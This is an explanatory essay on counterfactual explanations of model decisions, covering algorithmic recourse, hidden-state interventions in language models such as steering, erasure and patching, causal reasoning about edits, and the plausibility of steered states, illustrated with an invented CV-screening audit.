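# Latent-space interventions as counterfactual explanations of model decisions

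## Counterfactual explanations and edits to a model's hidden states

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if some specified thing had been different. In the usual example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that people subject to automated decisions should receive such explanations, and a large technical literature on how to compute them has followed.

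Researchers who study neural networks now also give counterfactual explanations based on changes to a model's hidden states. They change some of the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, see the answer change, and report that the network gave its original answer because of the concept those numbers represent. An auditor might conclude in this way that a hiring model rejected a candidate because of her gender. Research on loan decisions has already developed standards for judging counterfactuals about a model. These are a good place to begin, although they concern changes to a model's inputs rather than its hidden states.

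### Searching for the nearest approved applicant

Counterfactual explanations appealed to Wachter and colleagues in large part because people can use them without understanding the model. A modern network can contain millions of interdependent variables, and describing them would do little to help someone who was refused a loan. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts about her. It can help her make some sense of the refusal, perhaps contest it, and see what to change before she applies again.

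Finding such a statement is a search problem. Let $x$ be the applicant's data, $x'$ an altered version of it, $f(x')$ the model's score for that version, and $y'$ the score she wants. The model stays fixed and the search runs over $x'$:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the altered applicant gets exactly the desired score and grows as the score moves away from it. The second term, $d(x, x')$, measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the first term and sets how much missing the desired score matters relative to the size of the change. In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the score is close enough. Later authors mostly put the weight on the second term instead and minimise loss plus $\lambda$ times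 distance, so a large $\lambda$ strongly favours small changes. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses this form.

The choice of distance $d$ largely determines the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, using data on which such models are biased against Black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance that divides the absolute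 change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adds the results. With this distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and race again changed to white.

The nearest counterfactual changed the student's race, so the model's treatment of this student depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because any one counterfactual describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

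### Recourse and its standards

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person on what to change so that an automated decision about them comes out differently. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between asking what profile would have got a refused applicant the loan and asking what actions would have led to that profile. An answer to the first question need not answer the second, because actions have side effects. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe an applicant who is told that a further degree would get her the mortgage. She will be older by the time she finishes the degree, and age may be one of the model's inputs. Advice on actions therefore has to account for how the applicant's attributes affect one another, which Karimi and colleagues do with a structural causal model.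 They found that most of the literature had answered only the first question.

Five standards from this literature matter for what follows. *Validity* means that the change produces the intended decision. *Plausibility*, for an input, means that it could occur, which rules out a 22-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. *Sparsity* means changing few things, counted in a stated set of coordinates or concepts. *Causal consistency* means that everything that depends on the changed quantity changes with it and everything else stays fixed. *Faithfulness* means that the explanation matches the computation the model actually uses to reach its decisions.

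Validity is by far the easiest requirement to meet, but meeting it does not make a counterfactual believable. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, took an image of a nine that it classified correctly, and used three published methods to find a counterfactual seven. The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven. To a human viewer, the first was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, and the second looked like an image altered to fool a classifier. Only the third was a believable seven. It came from REVISE, a method that searches for counterfactuals in a latent space.

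### Two things called latent space

"Latent space" has two meanings here, which are easy to confuse because both involve editing a vector inside a neural network. REVISE edits a vector in a different network from the one whose decision needs explaining.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced the method to stop the search from wandering off to applicants who could not exist. They train a second model, usually a variational autoencoder, on the same data as the bank's classifier. An autoencoder has two halves: an encoder, which compresses an applicant's record into a short vector $z$, and a decoder $G$, which turns such vectors back into records. Since the decoder has learned from real applicants, most of what it produces resembles one. REVISE encodes the refused applicant,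 moves $z$ in small steps, decodes after each step, and stops when the bank's classifier approves the decoded record. The objective is the familiar one with $G(z)$ in place of $x'$:

$$\min_{z} \; \ell(f(G(z)), 1) + \lambda\, c(x, G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, 1 stands for approval, and $c$ is the cost of the change.

On a dataset of credit-card clients, an earlier method recommended that one client raise her latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which was a sparse but unrealistic change. REVISE spread the change over several attributes in smaller amounts, but it sometimes produced impossible clients. For one classifier, it proposed a client whose latest bill, about 2,060, was larger than her largest bill of the past six months, about 1,549.

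*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) presents a simpler related method that uses an ordinary autoencoder and drops the penalty for distance from the original, so the counterfactual stays close only because the search starts there. For one borrower whom a classifier predicted would default, a direct search over the features and Latent-CF both produced a counterfactual with a smaller loan and a credit score about 65 points higher. The direct search also raised the borrower's income from $51,000 to $79,500, while Latent-CF raised it only to $52,300. Averaged over a thousand customers, Latent-CF's feature values were also more typical of the data than those from direct search.

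Both methods edit a vector, but their output is an ordinary loan application. The bank's classifier processes it from start to finish, and anyone can judge whether such an applicant might exist. The drawback, as Altmeyer and colleagues point out, is that the realism comes from the second network. A convincing image of a seven may reflect what the autoencoder has learned about sevens more than what the classifier has learned.

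The other latent space consists of the explained model's own hidden states. Editing them leaves the input application unchanged, and the model computes the rest of its output from the altered values. This is attractive if the aim is faithfulness, because no second network comes between the explanation and the model. However, the edit doesn't produce an altered application to inspect.

### Hidden states

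Most work on such edits concerns language models. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector, often several thousand numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the vector there. Researchers usually call these updated vectors the residual stream, as does *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), one of the first papers on editing them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

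A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and position, $h$ for short. If $e$ stands for everything the model does to an input $x$ up to that point, and $g$ for everything afterwards, an ordinary run computes $g(e(x))$. An edited run computes $g(h')$, where $h'$ is a vector that the researcher has made out of $h = e(x)$. The output of that run, offered as an explanation of the original output, is a steered counterfactual. (Strictly, $g$ also draws on the hidden states at other positions, and an edit at one position leaves those from earlier in the text untouched.)

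Editing a hidden state can change a concept if, as researchers commonly assume, networks represent many concepts as directions. On this assumption, the further a hidden state extends along the direction for French, for example, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence and finds it much better for the claim that some concepts work this way than for the claim that all do. It also notes that where the assumption fails, an edit meant for one attribute may alter others.

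### The main edits

*Steering* adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is often the difference between the average hidden states on two contrasting sets of inputs, and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build theirs from multiple-choice questions. They write out each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that displays some behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the hidden state at that letter in each version and average the differences over many questions. To steer the model, they add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the larger of their two models, adding a vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction and modification) raised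 the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. On the same kind of test for sycophancy, however, the score fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the sycophancy vector.

The formula doesn't limit $\alpha$. Panickssery and colleagues kept it small because larger values degraded the text. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) found that responses became less varied as the steering strength increased.

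*Erasing* a direction takes away whatever the hidden state contains along it. With $u$ a vector of length one,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The product $h \cdot u$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$, and the edit reduces it to zero. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this edit the basis of an explicitly counterfactual method of explanation, which removes a property such as part of speech from the hidden states and tests how the model's predictions change. Removing one direction is seldom enough, so the procedure trains a classifier to detect the property, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what remains. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that this repeated process also makes random changes to the hidden states, and that the two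 newer erasure techniques named in its title are better targeted.

A gentler variant sets the state's component along the direction to a neutral value $b$ instead of zero, so that $h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$. Karvonen and Marks (2025) adopted it in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that simply erasing race and gender directions left some models unable to give a valid answer. They set $b$ to the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

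*Patching* replaces part or all of the hidden state with the values it takes on another input $x_2$. In whole-state patching,

$$h' = e(x_2)$$

A researcher might give a model the words "Paris is the capital of", copy in a hidden state from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and check whether the prediction changes from France to Italy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses thousands of such pairs to train models to predict the outcome of a patch. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, erasure tests how behaviour changes when some information is removed, whereas patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

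*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, is patching with a learned choice of what to patch. The researcher starts from a hypothesis about the computation, for example that some small part of the hidden state carries the country and the rest does not matter for the answer. Write $h_2$ for the hidden state on the second input and $R$ for a matrix whose rows are a few perpendicular vectors of length one. Then

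$$h' = h + R^{\top} R\,(h_2 - h)$$

copies over the part of $h_2$ that lies in the space spanned by those rows and keeps everything else from the original run. Training adjusts $R$ over many pairs of inputs until the output after each swap is the one that the hypothesis predicts. Since training selects the subspace for its effect on the output, it can settle on one that gives the right answers by a route the model does not ordinarily take.

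The last kind of edit uses a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. Despite the name it has little to do with the autoencoders in REVISE and Latent-CF. It works on the model's own hidden states and learns to rewrite each of them as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. Every feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and, for any given hidden state, an activation $a_i(h)$, which is zero for most features most of the time. People try to name features by looking at the texts on which they are active. To set a feature to a chosen level $c$, one computes

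$$h' = h + (c - a_i(h))\,d_i$$

Apart from whole-state patching, all of these interventions move the hidden state along one direction or within a small subspace. The direction may come from averages, a classifier, training on the output or an existing set of features, and whoever built it chose its name. In steering, the researcher freely chooses how far to move the state. In erasure the distance depends on the state itself, and in patching it depends on a second real run of the model.

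### The rejected CV

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to screen CVs for an accounting job, and the model answers "no" to a candidate named Anna. An auditor with access to the model's weights takes a few hundred CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. She runs the copies through the model and averages the hidden states in a middle layer for each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is her "woman" direction. When she runs Anna's CV again with that direction erased at every position in the layer, the model answers "yes". She concludes in her report that the model rejected Anna because of her gender.

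So far the auditor has shown only that the edit is valid, meaning that it flipped the decision, as it did for all three counterfactual sevens.

The bias against women in Anna's case is not typical of current models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, across some 6,000 real job postings. Of the thirteen models they tested for gender, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women and two showed no gap. The auditor's reasoning is the same whichever group loses out.

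Researchers do make this inference. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic detail to hiring prompts, such as a company's description of its own culture, led several models to favour Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. In one test, they looked at 63 CVs on which a model's decision had flipped with the demographic signal, and its stated reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. They then took anonymised CVs and added only an affiliation with a college, either a historically Black one such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The open models they tested favoured the first group. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race. Their strongest evidence that race was at work comes from editing the models' hidden states. When they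 neutralised race directions computed from a separate synthetic dataset, most of the gap disappeared. That result rests on average interview rates over many CVs, whereas Anna's auditor is explaining a single decision.

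## What question a steered counterfactual answers

Anna's auditor found that erasing the "woman" direction changed the model's "no" to a "yes". She could offer this one result as the answer to any of four questions.

- Which CV would the model have accepted instead of Anna's?
- What does the model do with Anna's CV if it represents her gender differently?
- How does erasing the direction change the model's decisions on average?
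- What would the model have answered on the occasion when it rejected Anna, had the direction been missing and everything else about that run been the same?

The edited run comes closest to showing what the model would have decided if it had represented the applicant's gender differently, but only if the edited direction is the model's representation of gender. The run produces no CV, so it doesn't show what an accepted applicant would look like. Estimating an average effect would require many CVs. Whether the run shows what the model would have answered on that one occasion depends partly on how the model selects its answers.

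### Why an intervention is not yet a counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things occur together in observed data. Intervention questions are about what happens when somebody changes something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to a model that refuses some requests. An association claim is that certain hidden states predict refusals. An intervention claim is that replacing a hidden state changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim specifies what change to the hidden state would have made the model refuse a particular harmful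 prompt that it had complied with.

An invented example shows the step from intervention to counterfactual, which is easy to miss. Suppose the model samples its answers at random according to its probabilities. Its output for Anna's CV is "yes" 30% of the time, and 60% of the time with the direction erased. The auditor can confirm both figures by running each version a few thousand times. In the actual decision, the model's answer was "no". How likely is it that the edited model's answer would have been "yes" on that occasion?

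Anna's "no" is evidence about the random number drawn in her run, so the chance that the edit would have turned it into a "yes" need not be 60%, which is the chance of a "yes" on a fresh run. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the original model outputs "yes" when the number is above 0.7, the edited model when it is above 0.4. Among the draws that would have given Anna a "no", those between 0.4 and 0.7 would have given her a "yes" under the edit, which is three in seven, or 43%. If the edited model instead outputs "yes" when the number is below 0.6, it still does so 60% of the time, but six in seven of the original "no" results, or 86%, would have become "yes". Every original "yes" would also have become a "no", even though the edit made "yes" more likely overall. Rerunning the models cannot distinguish these two arrangements, because both give a "yes" 30% of the time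 before the edit and 60% after it.

The difficulty disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer, because nothing in the run is then random. The edited run is exactly what the model would have produced under that edit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers can read and set every value in them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a rerun shows what would have followed from changing particular numbers, but not from changing the concept. For a claim about the concept, someone still has to show that the numbers represent it and say what should stay fixed when it changes.

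### Rerunning a text with the same noise

Most language models sample their answers, and the random choices accumulate over a long text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for holding this randomness fixed.

At each step $t$ the model computes a score, or logit, $\ell_t(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. Ordinary sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token. The Gumbel-max method gives the same probabilities by another route. It adds an independent random number $U_t(w)$ to each logit and takes the token with the highest total:

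$$w_t = \arg\max_w \,[\,\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\,]$$

The random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, under which the chance of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. The noise $U$ is now the only source of randomness, so once it is fixed, the model determines the text.

Someone who has only the finished text doesn't know the noise, but does know which token won at every step. That is enough to draw noise values that would have produced the text:

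1. Draw the winning token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w \exp(\ell_t(w))$.
2. Draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, cut off so that it cannot exceed the winner's.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals. What remains is the noise, $u_t(w)$.

The edited model then generates its own text with this noise. At each step $t$, it picks the token $w$ with the highest $\tilde{\ell}_t(w) + u_t(w)$, where $\tilde{\ell}_t(w)$ are its logits given the text it has generated so far. If its text runs longer than the original, the extra tokens use fresh noise. Many noise values fit the same original text, so the method gives a sample of what the model might have written, and a second run can give a different one.

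Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues used this method to check how much else an edit changes. They worked with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, both small by current standards. In GPT2-XL, they used MEMIT to edit single facts in the weights, moving the Louvre to Rome in one version and koalas to New Zealand in another. They steered LLaMA3-8b towards honesty. They also steered both models from male towards female with MiMiC, which transforms the hidden states for men's biographies so that their mean and covariance match those for women's. Finally, they compared LLaMA3-8b with its instruction-tuned version. For each pair of models, the original continued the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, and the method then generated the counterfactual continuations. Few of these sentences were related to the edits, so a precise edit should have left them almost unchanged.

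MEMIT changed the text least, with a normalised edit distance of 10 to 15% between original and counterfactual. In one example, GPT2-XL's original continuation described an event run by the American Federation of Teachers. Both MEMIT counterfactuals repeated that continuation word for word, while the gender-steered one replaced the event with a group guided by a reverend. In a separate sample of professors' biographies, gender steering changed the department of a man named Jonathan from education to microbiology and immunology.

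Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues note that part of this is a snowball effect, because once one token differs, the model computes everything after it from a different text. A small disturbance can therefore lead to a large edit distance. Even so, the edits were less precise than their names suggest, even on the fact they were meant to change. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Some of those that changed the city also changed other details. One moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and made its founder a pope.

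The noise model is an assumption, as Anna's 43% and 86% illustrate. Another standard way of sampling lines the tokens up in some order and draws one number between 0 and 1. It gives the same probabilities as the Gumbel method but different counterfactuals, which depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. The Gumbel method, which gives 43% in Anna's case, rules out the stranger results because the rerun can replace the observed token with another only if the edit raised the other token's probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. Other noise models share this property. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, Gumbel noise is the only choice if each option's total is a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution. That assumption comes from a 1927 theory of human judgement. A company that had logged its random seeds wouldn't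 need the assumption, because it could rerun its own sampling program, but the answer would then depend on how that program happened to be written.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to holding noise fixed token by token because it always favours the token the model originally produced, even if that token now means something else. In their example, a cautious player in a text game chooses option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the counterfactual scene, option 2 means facing a lion, but the token-level method makes the player more likely to choose it. They propose classifying the output first, for instance by the profession in a biography, and holding the noise fixed at that level. When they steered GPT2-XL on gender across 250 biographies, the most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level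 noise and in 4% with their method.

This is an improvement if the aim is a text that differs from the original only in gender. But the method is designed to keep the profession stable, so the 4% is weak evidence about whether steering itself changes professions. An auditor who used this method to look for side effects would hide changes in profession. When the output is a plain "yes" or "no", the choice between the methods matters less, since that token is the decision.

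### From edited states back to text

None of this produces the CV that the model would have accepted. Researchers first edited hidden states partly because they had no good way to write such texts. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, give the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of political commentary. To find out whether it reacts to the politician or to the adjectives, one would like the same article about someone else, but the choice of politician affects the topics, the adjectives and much besides. Their solution was to train a second copy of the text encoder to forget one concept while retaining others that tend to occur with it. With $\phi$ for the ordinary encoder, $\phi^{C}$ for the one that has forgotten concept $C$, and $f$ for the classifier's probabilities, they measure

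$$\left\lVert \,\mathbb{E}[f(\phi(X))] - \mathbb{E}[f(\phi^{C}(X))]\, \right\rVert_1$$

which is the total difference between the average probabilities with and without the concept. The averaging comes first, so if forgetting a concept makes half the articles look more positive and the other half equally more negative, the measured effect is zero. The measure therefore describes the classifier's average behaviour and can't explain its verdict on one article. It also assumes that one concept can change while the rest stay put.

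AlterRep, a method from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, reverses a concept instead of removing it. Take the sentence "The skater the officers love ___ happy", in which the language model BERT has to fill the blank with "is" or "are". The right answer depends on recognising that the blank lies outside the clause about the officers. The researchers trained classifiers to tell words inside such clauses from words outside them, which gave eight perpendicular directions $w_i$ of length one. Then they made two versions of the hidden state at the blank:

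$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_i |h \cdot w_i|\, w_i$$

Here $h_N$ is the part of the state outside the eight directions. The plus sign makes every classifier place the blank inside the clause, and the minus sign outside it. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, the plus version should make it predict a verb that agrees with "officers", which is wrong here. In the middle layers, the probability of the wrong verb did rise, by up to 14 percentage points. Editing along eight random directions produced only small changes that didn't fit the prediction. In other layers, the classifiers could detect the information just as well, but editing it did not have the predicted effect.

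Here "counterfactual" means a version that differs from the original in only one respect, as a footnote in the paper explains, and not Pearl's third level. The experiment shows how BERT fills blanks on average when its representation of the clause changes. Setting $\alpha = 4$ also quadrupled the size of the state's components along these directions, even where no sign needed to change, so the edited states may have been unlike any BERT normally computes.

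Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, went on to turn edited states into text. They used an encoder, $\text{enc}$, that compresses a short biography into one vector, and trained an inverter to recover the biography from the vector. The inverter guesses a text, encodes the guess, compares the result with the target vector, and corrects the guess over several rounds. To obtain a counterfactual biography they encode the original $s$, apply an edit $f$ to its gender, and invert:

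$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}(f(\text{enc}(s)))$$

Human readers took 86% of the men's biographies to be about women after a MiMiC edit, compared with 10% before. The edits also changed details other than gender. One original described Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handled a variety of issues. After the edit, "Ms. Wax" practised employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law, and after a stronger edit she practised only family law. Female-to-male edits made "developer" and "managers" more frequent, and male-to-female edits often replaced a doctor's "Dr." with "Ms".

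An auditor could read such a text, judge whether such a person might exist, and give it to the unedited model to see whether the decision changes. She couldn't do this with a vector. However, the inverter alters numbers and places even when nobody has edited the vector. A classifier of professions trained on biographies that had gone through the inverter without edits was 81.5% accurate, against 86.4% for one trained on the originals. Avitan and colleagues compare edited texts with unedited reconstructions to allow for this, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the edit from those of the inverter. The same worry arose with REVISE, where a second network supplied much of the realism.

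### From a flipped decision to a reason

Suppose Anna's auditor avoids the problem of noise by using a model that always gives its most probable answer. She now knows what the edit does in Anna's case. To conclude that the model rejected Anna because of her gender, she needs five further premises:

1. Apart from gender and whatever depends on it, the edit changed nothing.
2. The edited hidden state is one that the model could reach on a real CV.
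3. Everything that the model computes from gender changed along with it.
4. The "yes" came about through the mechanism that the model ordinarily uses to judge CVs.
5. The size of the effect is a fact about the network and not a product of the way she found the direction.

Each of these premises can fail while the edit still flips the decision. If the direction also carries part-time work, the model may have rejected Anna for that. If no real CV produces the edited state, the auditor has learned how the network behaves in a state that never occurs in use. The premise about dependants can fail because she edited only one layer. By that layer, the model may already have used Anna's gender to interpret a career break as maternity leave. Unless that interpretation is also changed, the model then represents Anna as no longer a woman but still on maternity leave.

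An unusual state may also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary CVs leave inactive, and that pathway may produce the "yes". A search for the direction that moves the decision most will find a large effect, even if the ordinary difference between men's and women's CVs has a small one.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred the meaning from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure doesn't show how many claims are false. On steering, they distinguish between having a control handle on a behaviour and finding a variable that the model itself uses. A steering vector that reliably produces politeness is a control handle, but it may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut.

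### When two reasons are each enough

Even if all five premises hold, a gap can remain. In a modified example, the model rejects every woman and also everyone with a two-year break in employment. Anna is a woman with such a break. When the auditor erases gender, Anna's answer remains "no", because the break is enough for a rejection. When the auditor adds the "woman" direction to the CV of Ben, who has no break, his "yes" becomes a "no".

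Removing a concept tests whether it was necessary for the decision, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Gender is sufficient for a rejection but was not necessary for Anna's. The same is true of the gap, so an auditor who relied on removal alone would conclude that neither contributed to her rejection. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term is standardly used for causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

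Removing a concept can therefore give good evidence that it caused the decision, but not that it didn't. According to Mueller, the philosopher David Lewis held that something is a cause if an effect depends on it counterfactually, but that a cause can also operate without such dependence. In the original example, erasing gender flipped the answer, so under the five premises gender would be a cause of Anna's rejection, though perhaps one of several. If the answer had stayed the same, the auditor could not have ruled out gender as a cause.

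Experimenters use "necessary" and "sufficient" in looser senses. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary if replacing its activity with an average nearly eliminates the model's preference for the correct verb form, and sufficient if swapping in its activity from a paired sentence moves the verb towards the form in that sentence. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls features sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in one language, and necessary if suppressing them harms reasoning in another, but it warns that it uses neither term in the counterfactual sense. These results are averages over a set of inputs, whereas *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) scores each example separately on both tests before computing rates. It found that when vision-language models had to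 name a capital, their answers depended more consistently on components for the capital than on components for the country.

The two tests can also rank reasons differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines the three features that a language model cites when it explains a decision, and finds that the features most likely to change the decision when altered are not always the most likely to preserve it when kept. In an advisor-recommendation task, the order in which Claude Sonnet 5 listed its reasons had a correlation of 0.571 with their necessity and 0.273 with their sufficiency.

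Applying both tests, as Mueller recommends, finds causes that removal alone would miss, but it doesn't show what happened in a particular run. He borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either one alone would have broken the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. Philosophers call this second case preemption.

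Two hiring models could both reject women and people with employment gaps. In one, a check for gaps runs first and, if it finds one, shuts off the part that reacts to gender. In the other, the part that reacts to gender runs first and, if the applicant is a woman, shuts off the check for gaps. Both models reject Anna, even with gender erased, and both reject Ben once the auditor adds it, but only the second model rejected Anna because she is a woman.

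To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to erase gender while holding the check for gaps at its value from Anna's original run. In the first model the check was on, so Anna still gets a "no". In the second model it was off, so erasing gender removes the only remaining cause of rejection and the answer becomes "yes". But the auditor can only do this if she knows that the other pathway exists and where it is, and she can't learn that from her "woman" direction.

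It is uncertain how often real models work like this. Preemption does occur in language models, where researchers have found backup components that take over when someone disables the usual one. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of components in a large language model being simultaneously and fully redundant. Their effects usually add up, so removing one measurably changes the output. An auditor who looks at the probability of "no", and not just at whether the answer flips, is more likely to notice that gender counted against Anna even though the gap alone would have been enough.

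## Plausibility: could the model have been in the edited state?

Anna's auditor needs the edited hidden state to be one that the model could reach on a real CV. Recourse researchers set a similar requirement for inputs, often a stricter one. If $y'$ is the desired decision, the counterfactual $x'$ should be likely under $p(x \mid y')$, not merely possible. A refused applicant's counterfactual should therefore resemble the applicants whom the bank approves.

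Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so researchers compare the counterfactual with a sample from it. A common score for implausibility is the average distance to a set $S$ of real members of the target class, usually the ones nearest to the counterfactual:

$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} d(x', x)$$

Another approach is to train a model of the data and compute the probability it assigns to $x'$. The law student with a grade average of 5.3 on a scale that ends at 4 would score as implausible on either measure.

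### Adversarial examples as counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers find one by searching for a very small change that flips the decision. The plain search for a nearest counterfactual does the same, and it doesn't favour inputs that resemble the target class.

Tiny changes to an input such as an image can be enough to change a model's decision because their effects add up across many parts. Suppose a classifier computes its log-odds for "seven" as a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and the weights average 0.1 in absolute value. Shifting every pixel by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favours "seven" raises the log-odds by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. That is enough to raise the probability of a seven from 12% to 87%, though no pixel looks much different. Real networks are not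 linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

The first of Altmeyer and colleagues' three sevens, which looked almost exactly like the original nine, is a counterfactual of this kind. The classifier does label that image a seven, but nobody writes sevens like that, so the example reveals little about how the classifier distinguishes sevens from nines in ordinary handwriting.

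Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so the same arithmetic applies to them. An auditor who trains a direction to change the output, as in DAS, can find an adversarial one. A difference of averages is less likely to be adversarial because the auditor computes it without using the output, although she can still add too much of it.

REVISE searches a generator's latent space to keep its counterfactuals realistic, but this does not always work. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that the decoder is nonlinear, so a path that ignores this can produce unnatural counterfactuals. Their distance measure accounts for both the decoder and the classifier, so the search follows the shape of the data. Some methods for hidden states use the same idea.

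### Exactly reachable, close and typical

In recourse, the target class is a decision, such as approval, but for a hidden-state edit it must be the concept the auditor wants to change. Anna's edited state should resemble the states the model computes on similar CVs from men, whether or not it accepts those men. A state like those it computes on recipes would be natural in some sense but would not help her.

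"A state the model could reach" can mean three things:

- Some prompt $s$ produces it exactly, so that $h' = e(s)$.
- It is close to a state that some prompt produces, so that $\lVert h' - e(s) \rVert$ is small.
- It is typical of the states that the model produces on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind.

A page of random characters produces a state that is exactly reachable but not typical. The average of a thousand natural states may be far from all of them, just as the centre of a ring is far from every point on the ring. Closeness also has to be judged against the usual distance between natural states. A distance of 5 is large if natural states for similar CVs are 1 apart and small if they are 20 apart.

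Whole-state patching meets the first standard at the patched location, because the copied state comes from a real run. But the states at other positions still come from the original input, so there may be no single text that produces the combination.

### Why no prompt produces a steered state exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered states almost never meet the first standard. They consider a model that adds the same vector $v$ to its hidden state at every position in one layer. They then compare a steered state from one prompt with an unedited state from another. Three theorems hold with probability one over the model's random initial weights:

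1. If $v$ is random, the two states differ.
2. If $v$ is the difference between the average states on two contrasting sets of prompts, they still differ.
3. If someone chooses $v$ to make the two states coincide at one position, they differ at the next.

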